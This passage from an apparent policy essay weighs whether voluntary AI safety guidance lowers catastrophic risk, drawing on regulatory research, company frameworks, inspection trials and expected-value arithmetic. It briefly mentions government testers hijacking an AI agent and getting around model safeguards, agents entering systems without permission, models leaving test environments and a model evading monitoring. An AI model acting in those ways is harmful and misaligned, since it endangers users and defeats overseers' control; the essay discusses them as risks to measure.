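Parrillo concluded that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow officially voluntary guidance, and he attributed this mainly to the structure of regulation, not to officials' bad faith. The pressure is strongest when a company needs a permit and can't tolerate a delay, because it will then do whatever it thinks the agency wants. Regular inspections have a similar effect. In a complicated field every company eventually breaks some rule, so it follows guidance to build up goodwill before that happens. Compliance officers inside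 the company also tend to favour following guidance, partly because their careers benefit from good relations with the agency.

The last source of pressure is the threat of enforcement. Parrillo's account of it amounts to a simple formula for the expected cost of ignoring guidance:

*q* × (*c* + *v* × *s*)

Here *q* is the chance that the agency brings a case, *c* is the cost of fighting it whatever the result, *v* is the chance of losing and *s* is the penalty. Suppose *q* is 50%, *c* is $5 million, *v* is 20% and *s* is $10 million, which is roughly the penalty for a first violation involving the cheapest models covered by the July draft of SB 1047. The expected cost of ignoring the guidance is then $3.5 million. A developer would adopt any recommended precaution that cost less than this, even though the developer would probably win in court.

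Where these pressures are missing, companies feel freer to ignore guidance. Parrillo's examples include workplace safety at smaller firms and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work.

An agency can relieve the pressure to follow its guidance by letting a company depart from it, but Parrillo found that agencies are often reluctant to do so. Competitors complain about unequal treatment or ask for the same exception, and every request takes up staff time. He recommends that agencies publish their reasons for each exception and apply it to similar cases. An AI regulator's willingness to grant exceptions could determine whether a developer with a better test than the official one can use it.

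If Parrillo is right, the federal MONITOR Act would put developers under the most pressure, because a company waiting to release a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would follow almost any recommendation. The EU's AI Office has less power over releases, but it can demand information and fine companies. NIST's draft guidance on misuse isn't backed by any power to approve releases, inspect developers or penalize them, so a developer can easily ignore it.

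This complicates the additivity argument. Companies respond to an agency's power over them as well as to the quality of its advice. If a regulator is powerful enough to make developers adopt its good recommendations, they will probably adopt its bad ones too.

### Who signed the EU Code

Most of the leading Western developers have accepted the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that accepted the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to TechInformed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach". Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories.

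The number of signatures makes the safety chapter look more popular than it is, because it matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Of those companies, however, Meta is the only major American developer that has refused to sign.

The Commission promised companies that signed the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits resemble a mild safe harbour, though a company can follow the Code and still breach the AI Act. Parrillo's interviews suggest that companies would sign for such benefits even if they disliked some of the Code's content.

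Signing also does not mean that a company has carried out the measures. The European Commission accepted that companies might need time for some of them, such as those on cybersecurity. Several signatories already had safety frameworks, so they may have promised the EU little beyond what they already planned to do.

### What changed in the safety frameworks

Public promises have clearly affected whether companies write frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). xAI's first draft was dated 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually, but the deadline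 probably made them do it sooner.

Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework 18%, with Anthropic's highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. They calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. A regulator could therefore triple the median score using only existing practices.

Governance, such as appointing an executive to oversee risk, had the most room for improvement. Copying the best practices would raise its score from 20% to 75%. Risk analysis had the least room, with a possible rise from 17% to 39%. Anthropic's 2024 objection that nobody yet knew the best practices was therefore stronger for measuring danger than for running a company responsibly. These scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that.

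Companies have since revised their frameworks, often by weakening them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions from seven developers and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one danger threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x" the pace of 2020 to 2024. It later dropped the number and referred only to historical rates, but announced that it had sharpened its definitions.

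The companies also added 173 new commitments. With these included, weakenings make up just under half of all the changes. Zhu used AI models for much of the classification, and no other person checked it independently. But when two different models classified a sample, most changes to existing commitments were again weakenings.

The evidence is less clear on whether regulation caused any of this. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The share of weakenings was 78% in three revisions before that date and 72% in five revisions after it, but eight revisions are too few to show an effect. The law could plausibly encourage weakening, because California can penalise a company for departing from its framework, and a company can reduce that legal risk by promising less. Some developers may have started doing so before the law took effect.

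Anthropic's compliance document commits the company to explain material updates within 30 days, in words that closely follow SB 53, so this commitment probably exists because of the law. But Anthropic also moved its security-audit commitments from its main policy into the same document, and did not mention the move in its account of the revision. Someone who read only the compliance document could think the audit commitments were new.

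The EU Code's effect is less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that several developers added sections on harmful manipulation to their frameworks in 2025. The Code made this one of its four compulsory risks that July. But researchers already knew about the subject, and the companies had commented on drafts of the Code, so the Code could have influenced the frameworks or the other way around. Meta refused to sign the Code, yet its 2026 framework revision added 57 commitments, more than any other revision Zhu studied, so companies evidently have other reasons to expand their frameworks.

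A regulator could get better evidence of whether its guidance changes what developers do by asking them to file their testing plans confidentially before it publishes new guidance. If a company had planned a test in March and the regulator recommended it in June, the regulator could not credit its guidance for the test.

### Promises to the White House and flaws that governments found

The Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 specific actions and scores each company on public evidence that it had taken them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

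The companies did worst on protecting the files that contain their models, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. That is worrying because a thief who obtains a model can remove its safeguards. But some of the 16 mostly use other companies' models, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as failure, so actual compliance was probably higher.

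They also pointed out that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI was already paying outsiders to test its models before 2023, so part of its 83% reflects work it had chosen to do anyway. The September 2026 accord could have the same problem, because the six companies are to announce plans for their controls but the public has no record of what they were doing before.

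Government testing gives clearer evidence of cause and effect, because a company cannot already have planned to fix a flaw it didn't know about. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US centre, then called CAISI, had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. Testers who combined them with a way of hijacking the AI itself could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The UK's institute had also sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

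Anthropic described a similar experience that month. British and American testers had found several ways around the filters that stop its Claude models from giving dangerous answers. In one case, Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of just blocking that attack.

These are some of the best examples of government expertise changing what a developer does. However, the companies chose which cases to publicise and may have been slower to fix others. The officials were also reporting a demonstrated flaw in a particular product, which is much harder to dismiss than a general recommendation. A regulator might therefore have more influence if its guidance came with an example of the failure it was trying to prevent.

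### What workplace inspections show

The effect of changed practice on harm is easier to measure in a field where harm is common. California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some firms in high-injury industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency did not select. After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%). The cost of injuries fell by 26%, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

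The researchers did not have the list the agency had drawn its names from, so they chose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry and region. Because this made the experiment less than perfectly random, the US Department of Labor, which reviewed the study, rated its evidence as moderate. The reviewers still thought the inspections explained at least part of the fall, because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

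The same researchers later studied a federal inspection lottery that covered 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, in the analysis they had specified in advance, an inspection reduced serious injuries by only about 4%, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated a larger reduction of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years. Inspections probably do reduce injuries, but the effect could easily be half the size of the Californian figure.

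Most other research has also found that inspections help. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. But almost all the studies were observational and their results varied enormously, so the two lotteries give better estimates of the size of the effect.

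Unlike inspectors, who enforce rules, the Frontier Model Division would mainly have given advice. The Institute for Work & Health's *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015) summarises a review that compared inspections with consultation. The reviewers found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not, and no evidence that consultation alone has an effect. They thought more thorough consultation might still work.

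A Norwegian trial tested advice directly. The researchers randomly assigned home-care services in 96 municipalities to an inspection, a half-day workshop in which inspectors gave advice, or neither. People found the workshops almost as useful as the inspections. But when Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues (2022), in *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk*, asked managers whether they had improved working conditions or soon would, the answers were quite different:

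| Group | Managers who had acted or planned to |
|---|---|
| Inspection | 97% |
| Advice at a workshop | 78% |
| Neither | 81% |

Only 36 managers in the workshop group answered this question, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the managers liked the advice but apparently did no more than managers who received none. The inspectors found violations in 28 of the 29 municipalities they visited and issued orders in all 28, which gave managers there a much stronger reason to act.

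In *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024) found that neither approach, not even the inspections, had a significant effect on employees' health or sick leave. Many employees did not respond, and the pandemic began during the study, so it may have missed small benefits. Managers may also have carried out measures that looked sensible but made little difference.

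These results suggest that an AI regulator should not expect much from advice if nobody checks whether developers follow it. Frontier developers might respond better than Norwegian home-care services, because they are richer, face much closer public scrutiny, and employ people who worry about catastrophic risk. But they also lose more by delaying a product, so they have stronger reasons to ignore inconvenient advice. Advice may work best as an addition to enforcement. One American study that Schubert and colleagues reviewed found that inspections combined with consultation might prevent more deaths than inspections alone.

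### INPO and rare nuclear disasters

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI because its worst accidents are rare and can harm people far from the company responsible. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

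Every American company that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to INPO. About every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers from other companies visits each plant to watch how people work and compare it with best practice elsewhere. The team gives the plant a confidential grade. INPO's president has traditionally announced the grades to a private meeting of all the chief executives, so a poor performer is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

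The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine a company or close a reactor, yet its member companies usually follow its advice. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why. The companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could ruin them all, so each had a reason to care about the others' safety. They also knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, would step in if INPO failed.

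The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much that threat mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little success. In 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping at work. INPO then sent the owner's board a very critical assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

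Plants became more reliable. INPO's president told the Deepwater Horizon commission in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to usually none. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and some poor plants closed. From the 1990s, competition in electricity markets gave many companies a stronger financial reason to keep their reactors running. Every plant joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers can't compare members with similar American plants outside it.

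The absence of meltdowns since 1980 is only weak evidence that INPO made American reactors safer. Those reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years in that time. If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, there would have been a 41% chance of no meltdowns. If INPO had halved the risk to 1 in 10,000, that chance would have been 64%, which is only about 1.6 times as high.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. Both INPO's teams and federal inspectors had visited the plant regularly.

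The six companies that signed the White House accord could set up a body like INPO, but they would find it harder than the utilities did. American utilities mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they lost little by sharing their methods. AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety technique may show rivals how a developer trains its models. An AI version of INPO would also need the backing of a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model, and the accord has not created one.

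### Measuring risk before a catastrophe

Levine and colleagues could measure a fall of about 9% in injuries because workers are injured often. Even with records from more than 800 firms, covering 1996 to 2006, they could say only that the true figure was probably between 2% and 18%. An AI regulator that watched six developers for ten years would have 60 company-years of experience and, with luck, no catastrophes, so it could not learn from that record whether its guidance had helped.

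The regulator therefore needs intermediate measures that it can observe often and that probably change with the risk. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of how dangerous a model is with a measure of how well its safeguards work. The company would commit in advance to the level of protection that each level of danger requires. For example, if a model can guide a beginner through most steps of making a pathogen, the company might have to show that expert testers need at least 40 hours to get around its safeguards.

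The UK's AISI reported in December 2025 that its testers had needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A regulator could track such figures before and after issuing guidance on safeguards.

| Intermediate measure | What an improvement would suggest | How it could mislead |
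|---|---|---|
| Hours testers need to defeat a model's safeguards | Misuse requires more skill and patience. | Criminals may know methods that the testers don't, or may steal the model. |
| Share of simulated thefts that security staff detect | A real thief is more likely to be caught. | Staff may know that an exercise is coming. |
| Time before staff notice that a model has left its test environment | The company can stop an accident earlier. | Escapes that nobody notices never enter the figures. |
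| Share of deliberately planted dangerous behaviours that a company's tests find | The tests would catch similar real behaviours. | Real behaviours may be harder to find than planted ones. |

A company can improve any of these figures without becoming safer, especially if it knows exactly how the regulator will measure them. The regulator could vary the tests and have outsiders run them without warning. It could also compare several measures, since several are harder to manipulate than one.

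A more serious problem is that a measure may track the wrong danger. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, company executives were visiting the rig, partly to mark seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. Such injuries usually come from falls and dropped tools, so their absence is little evidence that cement has sealed a well. The Center for Progressive Reform has published a similar criticism of American workplace inspections. Officials who choose which firms to inspect by injury rate alone overlook some with hazards that have not yet caused grave harm. The researchers suspected that financial trouble and violations of other laws might be better warning signs.

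Counts of AI incidents could mislead a regulator in the same way. Developers now run so many AI agents that they can count small failures, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission. Suppose a developer gives a recommended monitoring tool to a random half of its agents for a month, and each half does 10 million tasks. If the agents with the tool enter systems without permission 800 times and the others do so 1,000 times, the difference is far too large to be chance, and the regulator would have good evidence that the tool prevents ordinary intrusions. It would still need separate tests to find out whether the tool could catch a model that had learned to evade monitoring, or stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen.

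## The expected value of uncertain guidance

A legislature has to decide whether to create a regulator before anyone can measure what its guidance does. The defenders of SB 1047's division guessed that a 20 to 40% chance of good guidance would be enough, without calculating it. The calculation needs only a few inputs. Nobody knows their true values, so the figures in the worked examples below are illustrative, but the calculation shows how much harm the failures would have to do to outweigh the successes.

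### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the chance that guidance is good, and assume for now that it is otherwise useless. Good guidance cuts the risk of a catastrophe by a fraction *g*, compared with what developers would do if the state left precautions to them. Useless guidance raises the risk by a fraction *d*, because developers spend time on it that they would have spent on something better. Guidance lowers the expected risk if:

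*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *d*

Dividing both sides by *g* × (1 − *p*) gives a limit on how harmful useless guidance can be, relative to the benefit of good guidance:

*d* / *g* < *p* / (1 − *p*)

| Chance of good guidance | *d*/*g* must be below | If good guidance cuts risk by 10%, useless guidance must raise it by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 4.3% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 6.7% |

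Solving for *p* instead gives the break-even probability, the lowest chance of good guidance at which issuing it lowers expected risk:

*d* / (*g* + *d*)

If *g* is 10% and *d* is 1%, the break-even probability is 1/11, or about 9%. Expected risk falls by 1.2% at the bottom of the defenders' range and by 3.4% at the top. These are relative changes, so a 1.2% fall would take a 1% risk of catastrophe to 0.988%. The benefit is small, but on these numbers the defenders were right, because even the bottom of their range is well above the break-even probability.

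The defenders' case would be weaker if useless guidance displaced a lot of good work. Suppose a developer's own testing cuts risk by 10%, and useless guidance takes up 30% of its testers' time. If the developer drops its own tests at random, it loses about three percentage points of that protection, so *d* is about 3.3%. The break-even probability is then 25%, which is within the defenders' range. Guidance with a 20% chance of being good would raise expected risk by about 0.7%, while guidance with a 40% chance would lower it by 2%.

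### Adding guidance that is worse than useless

Some official advice does harm beyond wasting time, and NIST's standard for generating random numbers may be an example. A faulty safety test could lead developers to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

Suppose guidance has a 30% chance of being good, a 50% chance of being useless and a 20% chance of being harmful. With the original values of 10% for *g* and 1% for *d*, and with harmful guidance raising risk by *h*, the expected fall in risk is:

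(30% × 10%) − (50% × 1%) − (20% × *h*) = 2.5% − (20% × *h*)

This is positive only if *h* is less than 12.5%. Because harmful guidance is less likely than good guidance, the expected value can be positive even if harmful guidance would do slightly more damage than good guidance would do good.

If *h* is 5%, expected risk falls by 1.5%. The next table changes one input at a time to find where that benefit disappears.

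| Input | Starting value | Value at which guidance stops lowering risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of good guidance (useless guidance makes up the difference) | 30% | 16% |
| Benefit of good guidance, *g* | 10% | 5% |
| Harm from useless guidance, *d* | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of harmful guidance (replacing useless guidance) | 20% | 58% |
| Damage from harmful guidance, *h* | 5% | 12.5% |

The first two inputs have to change by the smallest proportion, the first by a little under half and the second by exactly half. A critic who thinks the defenders were too optimistic by a factor of two about either one should therefore oppose the guidance. The damage from harmful guidance would have to be two and a half times as large as assumed to have the same effect.

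Some theoretical work supports including a harmful case. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models one company that creates a general-purpose AI system and specialist companies that adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak safety rules aimed mainly at the specialists can make the final product less safe, while stronger, well-placed rules can help. A plausible reason is that the first company invests less in safety when it expects others to make up the difference. SB 1047's guidance was for the companies that build the general-purpose models, so it would have avoided this problem.

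Making guidance voluntary does not necessarily make it safer. If developers ignore half of all guidance, good and bad alike, the benefits and harms both halve, so guidance that would have raised expected risk still raises it. Voluntary guidance is safer only if developers can recognise bad advice and feel free to reject it. Suppose harmful guidance would raise risk by 15%, so that the mixture above would raise expected risk by 0.5%. If developers rejected half of the harmful advice and followed everything else, expected risk would fall by 1%. Parrillo's interviews suggest that companies under a powerful agency would often follow the bad advice anyway.

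### What expert estimates add

Several groups have asked experts how much safety measures would reduce AI risks, which gives a rough idea of how large *g* could be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these surveys. In late 2025, 272 experts answered questions about 24 AI risks in three rounds, seeing each other's reasoning between rounds. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years (such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses), with and without "pragmatic" efforts by companies and governments.

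With these efforts, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both are relative cuts of over 40%, but that is a loose upper limit on *g* because the efforts could include almost anything that governments and companies might sensibly do, and official guidance would be a small part of it. If guidance accounted for a quarter of the effect, *g* would be about 11%. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept their description of the efforts short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

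*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a narrower study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that AI capability, the estimate was about two-thirds lower, at 0.4%, if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. But an AI regulator's guidance would not cover DNA suppliers, and the experts assumed that the measures would be in place, so their estimates do not account for whether an agency would recommend them or companies would adopt them.

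The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI has a 75% chance of permanently taking control from humans if development continues at full speed. A good system of independent risk assessments, with a legal limit on each company's risk, reduces this to around 40%. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model on the same scenario. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Gan describes these results as conditional on judgements about risk, and the agreement between the two analyses is little extra evidence because they share a scenario. Both also describe binding limits, which should reduce risk more than guidance would.

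These sources make a *g* of 10% look possible but don't show that it is likely. Their experts could also be wrong about the risks themselves. Most participants in the epidemic study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, in a later exercise, generalists with a strong forecasting record predicted the results of a laboratory trial better than biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028.

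None of these studies examined how likely a regulator is to give good advice. The nearest evidence is *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey in which experts judged whether particular safety measures would work. They agreed most strongly about reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. A regulator that began with those two subjects would probably have a better chance of being right, though agreement that a measure works doesn't show how much it would reduce risk.

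### What revision and lock-in do to the result

So far the calculation treats the first version of the guidance as final. Take the simpler case again, with a 30% chance of good guidance and a 70% chance of useless guidance. Expected risk falls by 2.3%. Now suppose the agency later manages to turn 30% of useless guidance into good guidance. The chance of good guidance rises by 21 percentage points to 51%, and the expected fall becomes:

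(51% × 10%) − (49% × 1%) = 4.6%

The ability to revise is therefore worth as much as the original guidance. Revision would help even if the agency made many mistakes, because most of the guidance in this example starts out useless. Officials would have to spoil 70% of the good guidance to cancel the improvement.

The full 4.6% reduction in risk applies only after the revision. If the danger is spread evenly over ten years and the agency corrects its guidance after two, the average reduction is about 4.1%. If the correction takes seven years, the average is 3%. NIST took 14 years to reverse its password advice, and at that speed the revision would come after the ten years were over, too late to help.

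Lock-in makes failures more expensive. Suppose that without guidance, developers would soon have found a precaution that cut risk by 5%, but useless guidance leads everyone to standardise on something else. The cost of useless guidance then rises from 1% to about 6%, because the public also loses the precaution that developers never adopted. With a 30% chance of good guidance, expected risk now rises:

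(70% × 6%) − (30% × 10%) = 1.2%

The break-even probability has risen from 9% to 37.5%, near the top of the defenders' range. This is the best numerical case for Anthropic's position in 2024. It depends on developers being about to improve on their own and on guidance stopping them. Guidance is less likely to stop them if they can use alternatives.

Some commentators think lock-in is the normal result of early regulation. An article in Lawfare argues that legislating too soon does more damage than continued study, because legal mistakes persist. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) likewise warns that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. Gan is somewhat more reassuring about one kind of rule. In Gan's model, committing a fixed share of computing power to safety research has little downside, even before anyone knows how well the research will work, unless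 the research also makes models more capable. A rule that sets the amount of research can remain sensible when the methods change, but guidance that names a particular test may not.

### Lowering risk and being worth the cost

Guidance can lower the risk of a catastrophe and still cost more than it is worth. To compare the two, a government needs to know the risk without guidance, *R*, the value of the losses in a catastrophe, *L*, and the total cost of the guidance, *C*. If guidance reduces the risk by a fraction *f*, it is worth its cost when:

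*R* × *f* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that the agency costs $10 million a year and that five developers each spend $20 million a year following its advice. The total cost over ten years is $1.1 billion. Suppose also that the risk over the decade is 1% and that guidance reduces it by 2.3%. The benefit then depends greatly on the kind of catastrophe assumed. American agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million.

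| Catastrophe | Losses | Value of the reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Damage at SB 1047's threshold | $500 million | $115,000 |
| One million deaths | $10 trillion | $2.3 billion |
| Human extinction, counting only the 340 million Americans alive today | $3.4 quadrillion | About $780 billion |

The guidance costs far more than its expected benefit in the first case, somewhat less in the second, and far less in the last. A government worried only about $500 million cyberattacks should leave them to the courts or find a much cheaper regulator.

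For the catastrophe with a million deaths, guidance has to reduce risk by at least 1.1% to justify its cost. With *g* at 10% and *d* at 1%, that requires at least a 19% chance of good guidance, about twice the 9% needed to lower risk at all. Anyone whose estimate falls between these two figures should expect the guidance to reduce risk, but not by enough to justify its cost. The defenders' lowest estimate is 20%, just above the 19% required.

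The estimates by Saeri and colleagues start from a much higher risk but have the same ambiguity. With a 21% risk over five years, a 2.3% relative reduction is worth $48 billion if the catastrophe kills a million people. If it instead causes $100 billion in financial losses, which also counts as catastrophic in their survey, the reduction is worth about $480 million, slightly less than five years of costs.

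**Economists' estimates.** The most relevant economic analysis is by Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. In a rough version of his calculation, the share of national income worth spending is the product of three numbers: how strongly risk responds to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values this gives:

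0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even when he gave no weight to future generations. The exceptions were mainly scenarios with low risk and ineffective spending. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risk.

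These results support a generous budget for measures that work. They are little evidence of whether guidance works, because in Jones's model spending can never increase the risk. If guidance raised the risk of extinction from 1% to 1.01%, the loss to Americans alive today would be about $340 billion on the same assumptions. Higher stakes therefore increase the size of guidance's effect but don't change whether it helps or harms.

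Winter and Bullock argue that a measure with a 95% chance of wasting its money would still be worth it for a 5% chance of making the transition to very powerful AI go better. This holds if failure costs only money. But if guidance has a 5% chance of cutting catastrophic risk by 10% and a 95% chance of raising it by 1%, it raises expected risk by 0.45%, whatever the budget. Winter and Bullock mostly avoid this problem because they want governments to build expertise and access to information, which burdens companies very little, before regulating more heavily.

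Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test by itself. This is a reason for caution about proposals to spend whole percentage points of GDP, but it matters very little for an agency that costs $10 million a year.

**Compliance costs and delay.** Developers can probably afford to follow guidance. A Lawfare article on New York's RAISE bill said that writing and following a safety plan is probably affordable for companies with nine-figure computing budgets, and Anthropic's August 2024 letter called the amended SB 1047's burden feasible for companies like itself. But official estimates may be far too low. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* compares California's estimate of 120 hours for the first year of one risk-assessment rule with estimates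 of 400 to 580 hours from two AI models simulating compliance officers. The rule did not concern frontier AI, and simulated officers are weak evidence. Still, if developers' costs in the example were four times as high, the total cost would be $4.1 billion, and guidance that saved $2.3 billion would no longer be worthwhile.

Delays to useful products could cost more than the paperwork. A two-week delay to a product that earns $10 billion a year postpones almost $400 million of sales and makes customers wait. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks because it would obstruct progress with extraordinary benefits. The same article notes that Cass Sunstein, a prominent advocate of cost-benefit analysis, accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and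 nobody can estimate its probability. He would still want the government to choose the cheapest measure that achieves its aim. McGinnis's objection is strongest against mandatory approval before release and weaker against advice, unless the advice recommends long tests and companies feel they have to follow it.

The costs also start before the benefits. If the agency takes three years to publish its guidance and the risk is spread evenly over the decade, the $2.3 billion benefit shrinks to $1.6 billion. It shrinks much further if most of the risk comes early. Guidance that defines contested terms may take longer than three years. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, a "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

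An agency might never do this calculation properly. *Could Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis Stop Frontier AI*, a 2024 review of American practice, found that most official analyses are superficial and that agencies often write them after the regulation. The review concentrates on rules that affect the economy by more than about $200 million a year, whereas the guidance in the example would cost only $110 million. A published break-even figure would be more useful than a confident estimate of benefits, because readers could compare the break-even figure with their own view of the agency.

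### Whether to gamble on a first regulator

Some people were unsure whether SB 1047 would do more good than harm, but still leaned towards having the division because they thought a wider range of outcomes, including some bad ones, was better than the expected default.

Variance has no value in itself to someone who only wants to minimise the chance of a catastrophe. An agency that is equally likely to leave the risk at 30% or 70% is no better than one that is certain to leave it at 50%. People who favour a gamble need a further assumption, most naturally that the default is very bad.

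Suppose a regulator's guidance is equally likely to halve or double the odds of catastrophe. If the risk is 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. Halving them gives a risk of 82% and doubling them gives 95%, so the guidance lowers the average risk to 88%. If the risk is only 10%, the two outcomes are 5% and 18%, so the guidance raises the average risk to 12%. Uncertain guidance therefore looks better to someone who already expects catastrophe, because the risk has less room to rise.

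This argument is fragile because people are often wrong about the default level of risk. For someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, the gamble's gain if it is 90% exactly cancels its loss if it is 10%. Pessimists might even do best to act as though they were wrong, because the world is most likely to survive if they are, and a bad gamble could ruin that chance.

Variance can also help if the government keeps what works and drops what fails. This is the same benefit as revision, and it depends on officials recognising failure in time.

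Others think a bad first regulator would make it harder to create a good one. Anthropic warned in August 2024 that one of the worst things for the field would be for catastrophe prevention to become associated with "burdensome or illogical rules". Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that early campaigns had already done some of this damage. Policymakers had heard vivid warnings about AI and pathogens, and the people who gave them lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the current danger was limited. He added that SB 1047 had left an organised opposition that would mobilise faster next time. He would have preferred a focus on expert institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which had attracted less opposition than binding rules.

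The size of this effect can determine whether issuing guidance reduces risk overall. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a better-informed regulator will come later and cut the risk by 20%, an expected reduction of 12%. If useless guidance from the first agency lowers that chance to 40%, the expected reduction is only 8%. If the guidance has a 70% chance of being useless, the expected loss is 2.8%, which is more than the 2.3% benefit of the first agency's guidance.

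But this assumes that failure damages trust and success builds none. If good guidance from the first agency raised the chance of a later regulator from 60% to 80%, risk would fall by 0.7% overall. The argument also assumes that the second regulator would arrive in time. If half the danger comes before it could act, the damage from discrediting it falls to 1.4%, and the first agency is worth having even if its successes build no trust. Leicht acknowledged that his view was less persuasive if AI became dangerous in sudden jumps without large warnings first.

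Regulation has fared better since 2024 than he feared. California and New York have passed narrower laws, and members of Congress have proposed stronger ones. But this is weak evidence against the worry that bad guidance would discredit regulation, because SB 1047's division never had the chance to issue any.

### How much of the probability is a choice

The defenders objected to treating the quality of guidance as a matter of luck, since a legislature can pay for better staff. It helps to split *p* into two parts:

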